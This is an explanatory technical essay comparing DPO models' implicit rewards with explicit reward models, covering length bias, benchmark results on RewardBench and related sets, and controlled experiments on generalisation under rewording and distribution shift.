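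Lambert and colleagues report that the DPO models' scores were all large negative numbers, which would favour shorter answers. But Chen, Liu and colleagues had to correct for a bias toward longer answers when they used the implicit reward to choose among a DPO model's own answers. They suspect that this bias starts with the training labels, since human annotators favour verbose answers.

How strongly the implicit reward correlates with length depends on where the answers come from. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) linked text outside the training distribution to DPO's tendency to produce long answers. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises the results, the correlation was weak on preference data similar to the training data, but substantial on answers sampled from the trained policy. Adding a length penalty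 to the training objective made the outputs shorter, but length still explained 19 to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward on the policy's own answers in 11 of 12 settings.

A short calculation suggests why the direction could change with the source of the text. Suppose the answers come from some distribution $p$. Leaving out $\beta$, the average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$$

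If the policy wrote the answers, the second term is zero and the average can't be negative, so tokens tend to add to the score and longer answers tend to score higher. If the reference model wrote them, the first term is zero and the average can't be positive, so longer answers tend to score lower. For other text, the sign depends on which of the two models predicts it better. DPO on chat answers may well make a model worse at predicting Reddit comments than its reference model, in which case longer comments would tend to score lower.

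A bias toward shorter answers would produce reversed scores on SHP if voters preferred longer comments. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that chosen answers are usually longer in preference data. Dividing Tulu-2-DPO-7B's log-probabilities by length raised its ranking accuracy from 42% to 53%. But this explanation is still conjecture for SHP. Ai2 released the scores and texts, so anyone could test it by comparing accuracy on SHP pairs where the chosen comment is longer with accuracy on pairs where it is shorter.

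The Chat section offers some indirect evidence. Ai2 built one of its AlpacaEval subsets from two models whose answers have nearly the same average length, 1,790 and 1,774 characters. The three Qwen models in the table above scored 70.5 to 73.7% on this subset. The same models scored only 32.6 to 38.9% on AlpacaEval Hard, where the better answers come from Tulu and the worse ones from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Tulu probably wrote the longer answers, as newer chat models generally do. If so, Qwen's implicit reward was penalising length, and the same penalty could explain its reversed scores on SHP.

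Tulu-2-DPO-70B shows no such weakness on chat. It scored 98.9% on the length-matched subset and 100% on Hard, where it had written the better answers itself. A length penalty could explain its SHP score only if the penalty applied to Reddit comments and not to chat answers. This is consistent with the calculation above, but no measurement confirms it.

Explicit reward models have length biases too. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes a reward model trained on Anthropic's data that tended to score longer answers higher, across 4,000 outputs from a chat model. On test sets where people preferred the longer answer, this bias would raise an explicit model's accuracy even if the model judged quality no better. Part of the gap between the two types of model could then come from opposite length biases.

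Training data also affects how much the implicit reward depends on length. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) trained the same Tulu 2 model on different subsets of one preference dataset and tracked the implicit reward on a fixed test set. When the training was meant to make the model learn from quality instead of length, ordinary DPO badly underestimated the rewards and the model collapsed. So two DPO models with the same starting point can treat length differently, which fits the wide spread of SHP scores.

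### The type of text

The older sets differ from the Chat section in several ways at once. According to the catalogue entry *Stanford Human Preferences (SHP)* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2025), SHP takes its preferences from users' up- and down-votes in question-and-answer forums on Reddit. The other sets include summaries and multi-turn conversations.

The older preference sets all rely on human judgements, but that alone can't explain the lower scores, because Tulu-2-DPO-70B did well above chance on human votes about MT-Bench answers. Two 7-billion-parameter models from OpenBMB, the developers of UltraRM, provide a more telling comparison. One is an explicit reward model. The other was trained with KTO, and Ai2 scored it by its implicit reward, as it did the DPO models.

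| Model | MT-Bench human votes | Helpful | HHH | SHP | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7b (explicit) | 69.6 | 66.7 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| Eurus-7b-kto (implicit) | 69.2 | 51.1 | 66.1 | 40.8 | 52.4 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat (implicit) | 62.6 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 37.4 | 56.2 |

The two Eurus models agree with people almost equally often about chat answers, but the implicit one trails by 15 to 24 points on the four older sets. This suggests that the type of text matters more than whether a person supplied the label, though the comparison isn't controlled because the two models may have had different training data. StableLM 2 12B, a DPO model from Stability AI, has a similar pattern of scores.

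Multi-turn conversation can explain only part of this. Lambert and colleagues left the second turns of MT-Bench out of the benchmark because they considered those turns too different from what reward models had trained on, and the same could be true of the multi-turn conversations in Helpful. But many of the chat models did worst on SHP, which has no multi-turn conversations.

The source of the training labels doesn't separate the two groups either. Tulu and Zephyr learned from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat answers graded by a language model, but Starling also learned from AI feedback and did well on the human preferences in all four older sets. An explicit reward model trained on AI-labelled chat answers can therefore judge Reddit comments and summaries much better than Tulu's implicit reward did. Starling and Tulu also differ in base model, size and training data, any of which could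 explain the gap.

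## Later comparisons of implicit and explicit reward models

When Ai2 released RewardBench, its researchers wrote that how DPO models compare with explicit reward models had not been studied. A leaderboard can't settle the question, because the gap of about 19 points between Starling-RM-34B and Tulu-2-DPO-70B on Prior Sets could come from differences other than the type of reward model. Adding more models doesn't help much if developers of explicit reward models tend to pick newer bases or different data. To isolate the effect of the implicit reward, researchers would need to train the same language model both ways on the same preference pairs, then test both versions on the same new pairs.

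### The same model and the same data

Lin and colleagues did this with three instruction-tuned models and three training sets. The training sets were UltraFeedback, Anthropic's HH data, and Arena, a collection of votes from a public site where users compare two chatbots. Each trained model then judged held-out pairs from its own dataset, plus pairs from five other datasets. These are the accuracies in percent:

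| Starting model | Training data | Familiar data: explicit | Familiar data: implicit | Other datasets: explicit | Other datasets: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
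| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

The explicit reward model won 52% of the comparisons on familiar data, roughly a tie, and more than 90% on the other datasets. Lin and colleagues report an average accuracy gap of 3% under distribution shift and a maximum of 7%, though the largest gap in their accuracy tables is about 5 points.

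The 90% figure overstates how consistent the explicit model's advantage is. Three models, three training sets and three random seeds make 27 runs, and 14 wins out of 27 is 52%, so each comparison probably used averages over all five unfamiliar datasets. On individual datasets, the explicit version of Gemma-2B won in 11 of 15 cases.

Some of those results bear on Prior Sets. Trained on Arena, Gemma-2B scored 54.2% on HH as an explicit reward model and 52.4% as an implicit one. Trained on UltraFeedback, it scored 58.0% and 56.8%, and trained on HH itself, 70.4% and 70.8%. So the implicit reward can learn Anthropic's preferences, and a small explicit model that hasn't seen them also does little better than guessing. The explicit and implicit scores differed by less than 2 points in each case, compared with the 15-point gap between Starling and Tulu on Anthropic's Helpful data.

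Lin and colleagues also tried to separate two kinds of distribution shift, in prompts and in answers, using only Gemma-2B. For the prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, with labels from the same group of people. For the answer shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit model did better in both tests.

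The explicit models made one pass over the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the DPO models made two passes at 1 × 10⁻⁶. Lin and colleagues tried several settings for each method and kept those that worked best on UltraFeedback's own validation pairs. The difference in settings probably matters little on familiar data. For Gemma-7B, the explicit model leads by 1.4 points if both methods use the explicit model's settings and by 0.7 if both use DPO's. But the search didn't include unfamiliar data, so it doesn't rule out that the extra pass made the DPO models generalise worse.

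On RewardBench the result depended on the training set. The Gemma-2B models trained on HH averaged 68.5% (explicit) and 61.6% (implicit) over the four core sections, and those trained on UltraFeedback averaged 69.4% and 63.8%. With Arena the order flipped, and the implicit model led by 60.1% to 56.3%, largely because it scored 73.6% on Reasoning against 62.0%. (The implicit models' scores may be noisier than they look. On Chat they are all exact multiples of 1/96, on Chat Hard of 1/128 and on Safety of 1/192, which suggests that they come from only about a quarter of the pairs.)

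### Why wording matters more to the implicit reward

A natural explanation for the gap is that DPO models have a harder task. An explicit reward model only has to recognise good answers, while a DPO model must also become more likely to write them, and writing a correct answer is often harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues show that this explanation fails. They prove that an implicit reward can place every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.3, that factor is about 20. A reference model that generates a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore become a policy that generates one once in 50 million attempts, which is still too rare to be useful, even though its implicit reward ranks every correct answer above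 every incorrect one.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After training on 1,000 examples, the implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs and the explicit model in 98.0%, but the implicit model produced no valid routes when asked to write them.

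Their own explanation concerns what a training step does to answers outside the training set. Write $h$ for the internal representation that an explicit model's linear layer reads. If training adjusts only that layer, a step on one preference pair changes the reward of some new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$\big\langle h(\bar x, \bar y),\; h(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - h(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) \big\rangle$$

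A new answer's reward rises if its representation is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. The formula doesn't include the words themselves, and these representations tend to encode meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer should gain reward along with the original.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so training a model to prefer one word can lower its reward for another word with a similar meaning. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model answers a question with "yes" (probability 0.5), "no" (0.2), "sure" (0.2) or "never" (0.1). A small DPO step that favours "yes" over "no" raises the network's raw output for "yes" by $\epsilon$ and lowers the one for "no" by $\epsilon$. Because probabilities must still sum to one, every word's log-probability also falls by $(0.5 - 0.2)\epsilon = 0.3\epsilon$. The log-probability of "yes" therefore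 rises by $0.7\epsilon$, while that of "no" falls by $1.3\epsilon$ and those of "sure" and "never" fall by $0.3\epsilon$ each.

So the reward for "sure" falls, although it means the same as "yes", and the gap between "sure" and "never" doesn't change. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that if the internal representations stay fixed and every training answer is one token long, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens remains at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit model in the same setting can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones. With longer answers, training can do harm, because a step that favours one token can lower the reward of another that would have fitted in the same place.

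Real training also changes the representations, so the theory needed testing. In a deliberately simple experiment, Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with various statements and trained them to prefer answers such as "A truthful reply is yes" to answers such as "My judgement: no". They then tested the models on new wordings, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, but the implicit models' accuracy fell from 100% to about 2%, meaning that they ranked almost every reworded pair in the wrong order. A change of wording can evidently push accuracy below chance, which random label noise can't do. It is unknown whether something similar explains the reversed SHP scores.

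A more realistic experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained each both ways on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and separately on 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from a dataset called RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the UltraFeedback test answers. The average accuracies were:

| Test pairs | Chat-trained: explicit | Chat-trained: implicit | Math-trained: explicit | Math-trained: implicit |
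|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the explicit models did better on all the chat tests, while the implicit models did better on RewardBench's mathematics and code. The oddest result came after training on other mathematics, when the explicit models scored nearly 99% on RewardBench's mathematics and the implicit ones scored close to chance, well below the implicit models trained only on chat. Razin and colleagues treat the move to RewardBench's problems as a change of wording within a familiar subject, which fits their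 theory. They don't explain why the implicit models do so well when the subject itself changes.

In Razin and colleagues' table, the implicit models score lower than the explicit ones on reworded answers mainly because they were already 10.6 points behind on the original test. Paraphrasing lowered scores by almost the same amount for both types, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. Translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 9 to 11 points and the implicit models' by only about 3. This is slightly different from the paper's claim that implicit rewards are less robust to rewording. Razin and colleagues would reply that ordinary test answers are also reworded, since their content is similar to that of the training answers. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test with this table.

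The 10.6-point gap also conflicts with the near tie that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data. (Yong Lin co-wrote both papers.) The most likely reason is the amount of data. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, while Razin and colleagues made five passes over 2,000 pairs, until both types of model got more than 99% of them right. A model that relies on specific wordings should do worse when it has seen fewer of them. Nobody seems to have tested this by training both types on steadily larger samples.

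Razin and colleagues ruled out some other causes. The gap remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit score, averaged the explicit model's representations over every token, or varied the learning rate and $\beta$.

### Evidence that points the other way

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, report the clearest result in favour of DPO models. In their benchmark GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognising the stronger writer. Each answer comes in a short version, a long version and a long version with formatting, and some comparisons give the wrong answer the more attractive style. Liu and colleagues tested pairs of 13-billion-parameter Tulu models, one explicit and one trained with DPO, that had learned from the same preference dataset:

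| Training data | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, without reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward scores higher in all four comparisons, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. On the same benchmark's leaderboard, the best explicit model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 70.1, while Tulu-2-DPO-13B scores 63.8. Someone who saw only the leaderboard would conclude that explicit reward models work better.

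Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model accounts for the DPO model's advantage, because scores drop sharply without it. This isn't convincing, because removing the reference breaks the implicit reward, so scores would be expected to drop whether or not DPO models had any advantage over explicit ones. The mix of tasks may matter more. Mathematics and code make up half of the average, and the training data consisted largely of chat and forum answers. Razin and colleagues' implicit models also outperformed explicit ones under those conditions, so the two studies may not conflict. Separate scores for each subject would help settle this.

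Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, translated most of RewardBench's core sections into 23 languages. Scores for explicit and implicit reward models both dropped more than 8% on average compared with English, and the worst of each type dropped more than 13%. Scores for language models prompted to compare the answers dropped only 3%. The implicit models didn't drop more than the explicit ones, which suggests that the implicit reward isn't unusually fragile under translation. But these were finished models built on different base models and training data, which could easily hide a real difference.

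DPO looks worse on a more recent leaderboard. In *RMGAP*, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO averages 55.4, compared with 64.7 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 70.0 for the best Skywork model listed with it. The first two models both build on Llama 3.1 8B, so the base model doesn't explain the gap between them, but differences in preference data or training might.

Gopalan and colleagues, whose three-answer example showed how an inflexible policy can misrank answers, also propose a remedy called AuxDPO. It gives each training answer an extra adjustable number to compensate for what the policy can't express. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 14.3% relative to the starting model, and AuxDPO improved it by 32.4%. With the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8.2% and AuxDPO raised it by 18.4%. These figures are based on comparing the policy's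 own outputs for the two answers, not its implicit rewards, and the experiment included no explicit reward model.

They therefore show that DPO can be improved, but not that limited flexibility causes the gap between implicit and explicit rewards. If it did, implicit models should also do worse on familiar data, but in Lin and colleagues' experiments they mostly didn't.

### Scoring a model's own answers

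Lin and colleagues also tested how the gap affects training, using iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on new pairs made from the model's own answers. Gemma-2B generated eight answers to each new prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 5.88% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, and a first round of ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback raised it to 10.09%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.86% with explicit rewards, a gain of 3.8 points, and to 11.13% with implicit rewards, a gain of 1.0 point.

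Chen and colleagues got much larger gains from implicit rewards with their bootstrapping method, DICE, which added 8 to 9 points. They also report that DICE was competitive with explicit reward models trained only on the same initial data. One of their two starting models, Zephyr-7B-beta, scored 52.2% on Prior Sets, so an implicit reward that was barely better than chance on the older datasets could still improve the model that produced it.

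Part of the explanation may be that DICE involves easier judgements. Its prompts came from UltraFeedback, the dataset on which Zephyr had already trained, and all the answers to a prompt came from one model. The implicit reward was therefore never used to score Reddit comments or news summaries. Lin and colleagues used prompts from a different collection, which may be one reason their implicit rewards helped less. DICE also corrected for length and mixed in some of the original preference data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

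Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored answers also helps, because a large difference in score is less likely to be due to chance. Suppose that quality and score both follow bell curves and that the score identifies the better of two random answers 60% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.31. The highest-scored of eight answers will then be better than the lowest-scored about 74% of the time. The gain is small if the score is barely better than guessing: 52% accuracy on random pairs rises to only about 55% for the extremes of eight. Zephyr's implicit reward must therefore have been considerably more accurate on its own answers than on Prior Sets, or the method would have had little useful signal.

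For reinforcement learning, the size of the score differences matters as well as their order. Razin and colleagues found that explicit models separated the two answers in a pair more widely than implicit models did, relative to the overall spread of their scores. On UltraFeedback, the gap was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that wider separation makes reinforcement learning easier.

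Razin and colleagues tested only complete answers, but their mathematics results also suggest caution in using implicit rewards to score individual reasoning steps, because those scores must stay accurate when a solver words a correct step in an unfamiliar way.
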